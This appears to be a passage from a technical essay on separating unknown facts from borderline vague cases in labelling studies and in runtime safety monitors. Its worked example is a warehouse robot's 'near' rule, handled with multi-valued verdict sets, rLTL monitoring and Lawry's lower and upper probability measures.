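Context made people more certain and guidelines made them agree more, but most of the doubt remained in both tasks. The top 10% of 50 items is only five items. Items chosen for extreme scores also tend to score less extremely the next time, even if nothing has changed, which may explain part of the drop.

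Across all items, adding context increased disagreement by 3.54% for the comments and 2.06% for the words. Perhaps some annotators were unsure until they saw the context and then became confident of opposite answers. If so, the missing context had hidden a disagreement about what "toxic" means. Similarly, warehouse workers who don't know whether the scanner echo at 2.5 m or the one at 4 m is real might all answer "I can't tell", and then split over "near" when they learn that the man is at 2.5 m.

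A wide range doesn't by itself show that a fact is missing. A worker who knows that the man is at exactly 2.5 m might still accept any rating from 0.3 to 0.7 for "near". The word task is also less like a test with hidden facts, because when a word had several senses, Chen and Zhang chose one at random and supplied a sentence that used the word in that sense.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement often persisted when they collected more ratings and when they varied the amount of context. More ratings can't remove a real split, but they make careless mistakes a less likely explanation. Disagreement that remains with more context is better evidence that something other than missing information divided people, although even a longer passage leaves out some relevant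 facts.

### "Tall and not tall"

In *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates* (1999), Bonini, Osherson and colleagues, including Williamson, tested whether people treat borderline cases as a kind of ignorance. They asked some people for the smallest height at which it is true to call a man tall, and others for the greatest height at which it is false. There was a gap between the average answers. Similar gaps appeared for precise quantities that people didn't know, such as the height above which a man is taller than average. The team concluded that people treat "tall" as if it had a boundary whose position they don't know.

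The similarity supports that view, but it may also arise because people avoid saying "true" or "false" when either answer would be open to challenge, whatever the reason. The gap for "taller than average" should close if someone reveals the average, whereas nobody knows of a comparable figure for "tall".

Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed people a picture of a police line-up of five men of different heights. For each man, people judged several sentences true or false, or answered "can't tell". Nearly half accepted that the man of middle height was "tall and not tall", and slightly more than half accepted that he was "neither tall nor not tall". Few answered "can't tell" when asked whether he was tall.

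People don't normally talk like that about facts they can't see. Someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed won't say it landed heads and not heads. The results suggest that people distinguish a borderline case from a hidden fact when the wording of the question lets them. The results don't show that contradictions can be true, since people may have meant that the man was tall in one sense but not in another, and they don't refute epistemicism, because people could be wrong about what their own words imply. But a labelling form that offers only "near", "not near" and "can't tell" probably loses information that the labellers have.

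### Six possible causes

Labellers can disagree for more than two reasons. *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization*, by Dubois, Esteva and colleagues, describes six scenarios in which some objects fall between a category and its opposite. It uses "borderline" for all six, a much broader meaning than the term has here. The table applies each scenario to the warehouse and adds what would happen if every worker learned the exact distance.

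| Scenario | Warehouse example | After everyone learns the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual predicate | "Near" applies less and less well as distance grows | The split remains |
| Uncertain boundary | The manual defines "near", but the workers have forgotten the figure | The split remains until someone checks the manual |
| Closeness | "Near" means under 2 m, and a man is at 1.98 m | Everyone says "near", but only just |
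| Several agents | The day shift uses 2 m and the night shift uses 3 m | The split remains, though each worker is sure |
| Ill-known object | The woman behind the glass is at 1 m or 4 m | The split disappears |
| Ill-described object | The log gives only the aisle in which someone is standing | The split disappears |

Closeness hardly involves doubt. Dubois and colleagues compare it to an exam with a pass mark of 10 out of 20, where a pupil who scores exactly 10 has passed but isn't a clear example of success. Limited eyesight can also make a boundary uncertain. If workers can't distinguish distances less than 10 cm apart, people between 1.9 and 2.1 m away will seem like doubtful cases even under an exact 2 m rule that everyone remembers, though a tape measure would remove that doubt.

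Dubois and colleagues think many disputes about vagueness arise because people judge a proposal made for one scenario as if it were meant for another. A typical mistake is to confuse degrees of truth, which suit gradual predicates, with degrees of uncertainty, which suit hidden facts and boundaries. A network's output of 0.5 for "near" is easy to misread in the same way.

### Supply the facts and ask again

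A test based on the last column of the table could separate the two readings of "?". An engineer shows workers a set of recorded frames and asks whether the person in each is near. She then tells them the person's true distance, measured with floor markers, and asks again before they can talk to each other. If their disagreement disappears, it came from not knowing the distance. If it remains, more information about distance would not resolve it.

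Suppose 100 workers split evenly on whether the woman behind the glass is near, and split evenly again on the man on the open floor. Nearly all should call her near once they learn that she was at 1 m, but about half should still call him near after learning that he was at 2.5 m. A second group should answer twice without being told the distances, because some people change their answers anyway. The engineer should also offer answers such as "partly" or "it depends what you mean", so that workers don't have to choose at random.

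The test compares the same people's answers before and after they learn a fact, which none of the uncertainty estimates do. It also doesn't depend on whether the networks were trained on blurred images. But if people still disagree after learning the fact, that doesn't yet prove the case is borderline.

The workers may be applying different guidelines. If half learned a 2 m rule and half a 3 m rule, they will stay divided over the man at 2.5 m, although neither rule is vague. The engineer can check by asking each worker to judge a range of distances and explain her answers. Workers with exact rules will switch answers abruptly and confidently at their own cutoff, and giving them all the same guideline should end the split. Workers who find "near" vague are more likely to hesitate over a range of distances. A new guideline might make them unanimous too, but they would then be answering a different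 question.

If the workers still disagree, the engineer may also have left out a relevant fact. Perhaps some of them think "near" depends on whether the man is walking towards the robot, which they can't tell from the distance alone. The case may look borderline only because nobody has thought of the relevant fact, as with the question of where a snake's tail begins, which turned out to have an anatomical answer. The engineer can add the man's speed, his direction and a view from above, but she can't prove that she has included every relevant fact.

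The way she presents the facts can also bias the result. "He was 2.5 m away, inside the braking zone" contains a hint about how to answer. If a split then disappears, the workers may have guessed which answer she expected, not just learned a fact.

A monitor can't run this test during a journey, but it can use the results if they apply to a measurable range and not only to the frames tested. Suppose workers who know the distance disagree about whether a person is "near" whenever that person stands between 2 and 3 m away. A robot that measures 2.5 m then has evidence of a borderline case, while echoes at 1 m and 4 m are evidence that it doesn't know the person's distance. Finding such a range is easiest for a word like "near", which depends mostly on one quantity. For "grasped", an engineer would first have to find out which measurements of the fingers and the object matter, and a distance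 between learned embeddings may not correspond to any of them.

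## How could a monitor report and act on the two separately?

Suppose a labelling test finds that "near" is borderline from 2 to 3 m. A monitor that stores these limits can distinguish unknown from borderline cases by reporting the verdict set (the values that the evidence leaves possible) instead of reducing it to "?".

The monitor described below is a hypothetical example. The three-valued logic, the calculation with sets, the narrowing of final values and the probabilities come from published work, where each serves a different purpose. The combination, the actions for each set and all the warehouse figures are new.

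### Agreeing on a borderline range

*A Bipolar Framework for Combining Beliefs about Vague Propositions* (Lawry and Dubois, 2012) describes how people who use a vague word differently can agree on a borderline range. In its example, two people know the UK inflation rate, but one calls it low and the other calls it not low. Each person treats rates up to a lower threshold as definitely low and rates above an upper threshold as definitely not low. If the first person lowers the lower threshold and the second raises the upper one, both can call the present rate borderline.

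The most cautious of the four rules for merging opinions returns "true" or "false" only when both people chose that verdict, and "borderline" otherwise. If the day shift counts people as near up to 2 m and the night shift up to 3 m, this rule makes everyone between 2 and 3 m borderline.

The same rule would be a mistake for sensors. If one scanner measures the woman behind the glass at 1 m and another at 4 m, "borderline" would suggest that she is two or three metres away, which matches neither reading. The correct record is {true, false}. Lawry and Dubois assume that the statements are vague and that the people involved are willing to adjust their definitions, and neither assumption holds when scanners disagree.

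### Seven verdicts instead of three

Three values form 2³ − 1 = 7 non-empty sets. *Plurivalent Logics* (Priest, 2014) gives the general construction, which turns any logic with *n* values into one with 2ⁿ − 1. To combine two sets, we apply the original table to every pair made of one member from each set and collect the results. Suppose "near" has the set {true, borderline} and the robot is moving fast. Under Kleene's tables, the rule "no person is near, or the robot is moving slowly" is false if "near" is true and borderline if "near" is borderline, so the rule has the set {false, borderline}. If the robot is moving slowly, the rule is true in both cases and has the set {true}.

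For Priest, a sentence with the set {true, false} has both values, whereas a monitor's set contains one correct value and others that more evidence could remove. In Priest's main definition, a sentence is acceptable if at least one of its values is acceptable. A robot that drives fast past the glass partition would pass by that standard, because {true, false} contains "true". A safety monitor needs the stricter standard that Priest considers in an appendix, which requires every value to be acceptable.

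Priest also allows a sentence to have no value, which is represented by the empty set. Correct evidence can't rule out all three values, so a monitor could treat the empty set as a sign of a faulty sensor or a wrong assumption. If any part of a sentence has no value, the whole sentence has none, so one contradictory reading would make the verdict on the whole rule empty.

The table lists the seven sets with a suitable response to each.

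| Verdict set for "near" | Example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| true | 1.5 m | move slowly |
| false | 3.6 m | drive at normal speed |
| borderline | 2.5 m | apply the policy for borderline cases |
| true, false | 1.0 or 4.0 m | sense further |
| true, borderline | 1.8 to 2.3 m | sense further, then apply the policy if the case is borderline |
| borderline, false | 2.8 to 3.2 m | sense further, then apply the policy if the case is borderline |
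| true, borderline, false | 1 to 4 m | sense further, then apply the policy if the case is borderline |

The order matters in the last three rows. If the policy is to pass borderline people at half speed, a robot that applied it before sensing could pass someone 1 m away at that speed. While it gathers evidence, the robot should move slowly whenever "true" is still in the set. This precaution ends when the evidence arrives, but the policy applies until somebody changes it.

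The operator could treat borderline cases as near, or lower the robot's speed gradually between 3 m and 2 m. She also has to decide how to record these cases. *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases* (Lawry, 2014) describes a witness who tells a court that a suspect is short. The witness could be charged with perjury if the suspect is clearly not short, but if he is borderline short, people might at most question her choice of word. The operator could likewise record fast driving past a borderline person separately from clear breaches.

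A neutral policy is also possible. In one of their simulations, Crosscombe and Lawry gave every statement a payoff. An agent gained that amount for calling the statement true, lost it for calling the statement false, and neither gained nor lost anything for calling it borderline. A warehouse operator would seldom want a neutral policy, because slowing down adds a few seconds and driving fast may hurt someone.

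The policy also determines when further sensing is worthwhile. If the robot treats borderline people as near, it moves slowly whichever value in a {true, borderline} verdict is correct, so a better measurement wouldn't change its speed.

### Three people and a robot that never slows down

Suppose the rule is "whenever a person is near, move slowly", and the robot drives fast the whole time. It passes someone about 3.6 m away, then the woman behind the glass, who is either 1.0 or 4.0 m away, then the man on the open floor, about 2.5 m away. Before it reaches the man, it gets a clear view past the end of the partition, which shows that the woman was 4.0 m away.

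| Step | Distance | "Near" | Rule so far | Possible final values | LTL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 m | false | true | true, borderline, false | ? |
| 2 | 1.0 or 4.0 m | true, false | true, false | true, borderline, false | ? |
| 2, after the clear view | 4.0 m | false | true | true, borderline, false | ? |
| 3 | 2.5 m | borderline | borderline | borderline, false | ? |

LTL3 requires "near" to be true or false at every step, so the last column is based on the assumption that the perception software leaves the entry blank when it can't determine the value, and that the monitor then checks both values. The verdict is then "?" after every step.

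"Whenever" takes the minimum over all steps, so the rule's value can fall but never rise. After step 3 it is at most ½. The final value will be "false" if the robot later drives fast past someone who is clearly near, and "borderline" otherwise. No later observation can make it "true", but a new cut-off could.

The man at 2.5 m rules out "true" wherever the woman stood. The clear view shows that the robot did not break the rule at step 2, which had been in doubt, so "false" remains possible only because of what the robot may do next. If the operator switches the robot off after step 3, the verdict is {borderline}, and there is nothing left to investigate. Had the woman been at 1.0 m, the verdict would have been {false} from then on.

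A published monitor narrows the final value in much the same way. Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018), in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, use a logic with five values for how badly a trace violates a property. If a drone is supposed to be stable throughout its mission, the monitor prints four symbols, which answer four questions:

- Is the drone always stable?
- Is it stable from some point on?
- Is it stable infinitely often?
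- Is it stable at least once?

Each symbol is 1 for yes, 0 for no or "?" for undecided. Mascle and colleagues prove that a symbol never changes once it is 0 or 1, so the output "0???" after a shaky take-off rules out the best value. When the drone steadies, the output becomes "0??1". An LTL3 monitor would have returned false during take-off and never recorded the improvement.

They also report that all the formulas tested by Bauer and colleagues are monitorable in the new logic, including the many that are not monitorable under LTL3. The gain is limited, because a formula counts as monitorable if the monitor can settle just one symbol. For "the robot returns to its charger again and again", the monitor can establish only that the robot has been there once. The seven sets don't help with this property, since no finite trace rules out any of the three values.

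In the logic that Mascle and colleagues use, "stable" is either true or false at each moment, and the five values include intermediate ones that depend on how often it is true. So the man at 2.5 m would again have to be either near or not near.

### Two ordinary monitors get most of the way

An engineer could build much of this from existing software. Lawry represents a three-valued statement with two ordinary truth values, one for whether it is clearly true and one for whether it is not clearly false. For "near", the two tests are "within 2 m" and "within 3 m". The engineer can therefore run two copies of an ordinary monitor, one with each cut-off, and compare their verdicts on the rule.

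| "Near" means within 3 m | "Near" means within 2 m | Possible final values |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| false | true | borderline |
| false | false | false |
| ? | true | true, borderline |
| false | ? | borderline, false |
| ? | ? | true, borderline, false |

After the robot passes the man at 2.5 m, the copy with the 3 m cut-off returns false and the copy with the 2 m cut-off returns "?". Together they give {borderline, false}, as in the trace.

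The table has six rows and lacks a seventh, {true, false}. (Ferrando and Malvone's six verdicts have the same gap, with "undefined" in place of "borderline".) Suppose the robot shuts down right after it passes the glass partition, before it gets a clear view. Both copies return "?", as they would if the woman could have been anywhere from 1 to 4 m away. But she was either 1.0 m away, where both copies would return false, or 4.0 m away, where both would return true, so "borderline" is impossible. The engineer can recover the missing verdict by running both copies once for each possible distance and collecting the results.

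### When do lost links matter?

The two copies lost information because each had its own "?" and nothing recorded that the two had to agree. The same can happen whenever a monitor combines sets or ranges one at a time.

Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, show this with a processor whose load over the last three readings must total at most 15. The first reading is missing but must have been between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. The monitor keeps a running total by adding each new reading and subtracting the one that is now too old. After 4 and 5, the total is between 10 and 14. The monitor then adds 7 and subtracts the missing reading. If it works with ranges, it gets 12 to 20 and can't reach a verdict. But the number it subtracts is the same one it added at the start, so the two cancel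 and the total is 4 + 5 + 7 = 16, which is over the limit.

Kallwies and colleagues handle a missing reading by keeping it as a variable. A solver then checks whether "the rule holds" is consistent with everything on record, and does the same for "the rule fails". The monitor drops any verdict that isn't consistent. A monitor with seven sets of possible verdicts would need a third check, for "borderline".

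In a case study by Kallwies and colleagues that analysed heartbeats, monitors that used ranges couldn't recover after even a short gap in the data, whereas the monitor with variables could. However, the formula that monitor keeps may grow with every unknown reading. Kallwies and colleagues prove that a fixed amount of memory is enough if the rule uses only true-or-false values or only linear arithmetic, but not for every rule that mixes the two. A rule that compares distances with limits and then combines the true-or-false results is a mixed rule.

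The links between undecided statements often don't matter. According to Ciucci and colleagues, an engineer can ignore them if one admissible way of filling the gaps makes every undecided statement true and another makes every one false. Calculating step by step is then safe for any sentence that joins the statements with "and" and "or", as long as it negates all of them or none.

The three men at 2.3, 2.5 and 2.7 m meet this condition, because the lowest cut-off makes none of them near and the highest makes all of them near. "None of the three is near" therefore gets the right value. So does the robot's rule, in which "near" occurs only after a "not". The sentence "the man at 2.7 m is near and the man at 2.3 m is not" negates one statement but not the other, so it may not get the right value.

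The case of the woman behind the glass doesn't meet the condition, because she must be at exactly one of the two distances. Even "she is at 1 m or she is at 4 m", which contains no negation and has to be true, comes out as {true, false}. In such cases, labelling each statement separately can lose everything the evidence showed.

An engineer may also want "near or not near" to be true of the man at 2.5 m. *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines* (Lawry, 2015) proves that only supervaluations can do this while also giving logically equivalent sentences the same value and treating the negation of a borderline sentence as borderline. The monitor would then have to check whole sentences on each sharpening of "near".

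### How likely is each value?

A verdict set shows which values are possible but not how probable they are. Lawry adds these probabilities, using an example in which someone is unsure of both a suspect's height and the two thresholds for "short". Each combination of a height and two thresholds makes "the suspect is short" true, borderline or false. The probability of each value is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations that produce it.

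Lawry summarises the result with two numbers. The lower measure is the probability that the statement is true, and the upper measure is the probability that it is not false. The gap between them is the probability that it is borderline. For the robot, suppose the limits are fixed at 2 m and 3 m:

| What the scanner shows | True | Borderline | False | Lower | Upper | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
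| 1.0 m or 4.0 m, equally likely | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 m | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 m (50%), 2.5 m (30%) or 4.0 m (20%) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The 2.5 m row involves no uncertainty, since the man is certainly a borderline case.

The last column is the average of the lower and upper measures, which Lawry uses to connect his approach with fuzzy logic. A monitor should report both measures rather than only their average, because the average is 0.5 for both the woman behind the glass and the man on the open floor.

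The gap also helps an engineer decide whether to measure again. With three possible echoes, a perfect measurement has a 70% chance of giving a clear answer and a 30% chance of showing that the case is borderline. At 2.5 m, the chance of a clear answer is zero. If the robot is driving fast, the same numbers give a 50% chance that it is clearly breaking the rule, a 30% chance of a borderline breach and a 20% chance that it is keeping the rule.

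Links matter for probabilities too. Lawry cites a theorem that the lower measure of "A or B" is the lower measure of A plus that of B, minus that of "A and B". Suppose the robot sees the double echo in two successive frames, and each frame gives a 50% chance that the woman is clearly near. If the same reflection causes both echoes, the chance that she was clearly near in at least one frame is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 50%. If the two frames were independent, it would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 75%. An engineer who wrongly assumed independence would overstate the risk, and more so with each additional frame.

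### Isn't one "?" enough?

If the robot does the same safe thing in every doubtful case, its speed doesn't depend on distinguishing unknown from borderline. Moving slowly past anyone who might be near protects both the woman behind the glass and the man on the open floor. If the operator also wants the robot to move slowly past borderline people, the seven verdicts reduce to two for setting its speed, {false} and everything else.

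A single "?" is not enough when the robot responds to it by gathering more evidence. Suppose the robot stops at every "?" and scans until it can classify the person as near or not near. This works at the partition, because the robot can move to where the glass no longer blocks its view. On the open floor, the man is working at a bench, and the robot measures 2.50 m, then 2.49 m, then 2.51 m. The verdict stays "?", and the robot waits until he leaves, because more scans can't settle whether he is near. If the verdict had been {borderline}, the robot could have driven on after the first scan at whatever speed the policy allows.

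The operator could add a time limit, but no single limit suits both cases. If the robot waits 10 seconds at every "?" and meets 200 borderline cases in a shift, it wastes about 33 minutes. If it waits only one second, it gives up at the partition before it reaches a better viewpoint.

A monitor with separate verdicts still needs time limits. The verdict {true, false} means that the answer would be clear if the robot could get it, but there may be no position from which the robot can see the woman, and it could then wait forever. The operator needs a fallback for such cases. The cautious one is to assume that the woman is near, though she may really be 4 m away.

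### The edges are sharp too

Like any three-valued account, the monitor replaces one sharp cut-off for "near" with two. Ciucci and colleagues accept the philosopher Stewart Shapiro's suggestion that these sharp cut-offs can be treated as artefacts of the model. They also cite Sainsbury, who argues that adding "borderline borderline" cases wouldn't help, because the important question would still be which cases are definitely true and which definitely false.

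A sharp limit can cost money even if it is an artefact. Suppose the scanner can be wrong by 5 cm and gives a distance of 2.97 m. The verdict set is {borderline, false}, so the robot should sense further. A better scanner might show which side of 3 m the person is on, but that limit only summarises what some workers said, and another group might have put it at 2.9 m. The engineer would be paying for more precision than the word has. If people were spread evenly between 0 and 5 m, 4% of them would be within 5 cm of one of the two limits.

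A single cut-off would put only 2% of people that close to a line, but an error there turns "near" into "not near". With two limits, the same error only turns a clear case into a borderline one, or vice versa.

The edges matter more for rules that begin with "whenever". Suppose the robot drives fast past someone at 3.02 m, and a small error gives a reading of 2.99 m. A monitor that treats the reading as exact records "borderline" for "near", which rules out "true" for the rule for the rest of the run. If it allows for the error, it records {borderline, false} for "near", and "true" remains possible for the rule.

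Changing the speed gradually between the two limits makes the edges nearly harmless for driving, but the logged verdict would still change suddenly from "false" to "borderline".

Lawry allows the edges to be uncertain. Suppose the lower limit is equally likely to be 1.8, 2.0 or 2.2 m. A person at 1.9 m is clearly near with probability 2/3 and borderline with probability 1/3. At 2.1 m, the probabilities are reversed. With more candidate limits, the change from clearly near to borderline becomes smoother.

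We need to specify what these probabilities describe. Williamson would say that "near" has a real cut-off. Lawry assumes only that people deciding what to say find it useful to act as if the word had a correct interpretation, which for him includes a borderline range. In the warehouse, the probabilities could describe where a larger survey of workers would put the limit.

The engineer should store them separately from the probabilities for distance. If a person is equally likely to be at 1.9 or 2.1 m, the chance that she is clearly near is 1/2. A perfect scanner would change that to 2/3 if she is at 1.9 m, or 1/3 if she is at 2.1 m. After that, only asking more workers could change it.
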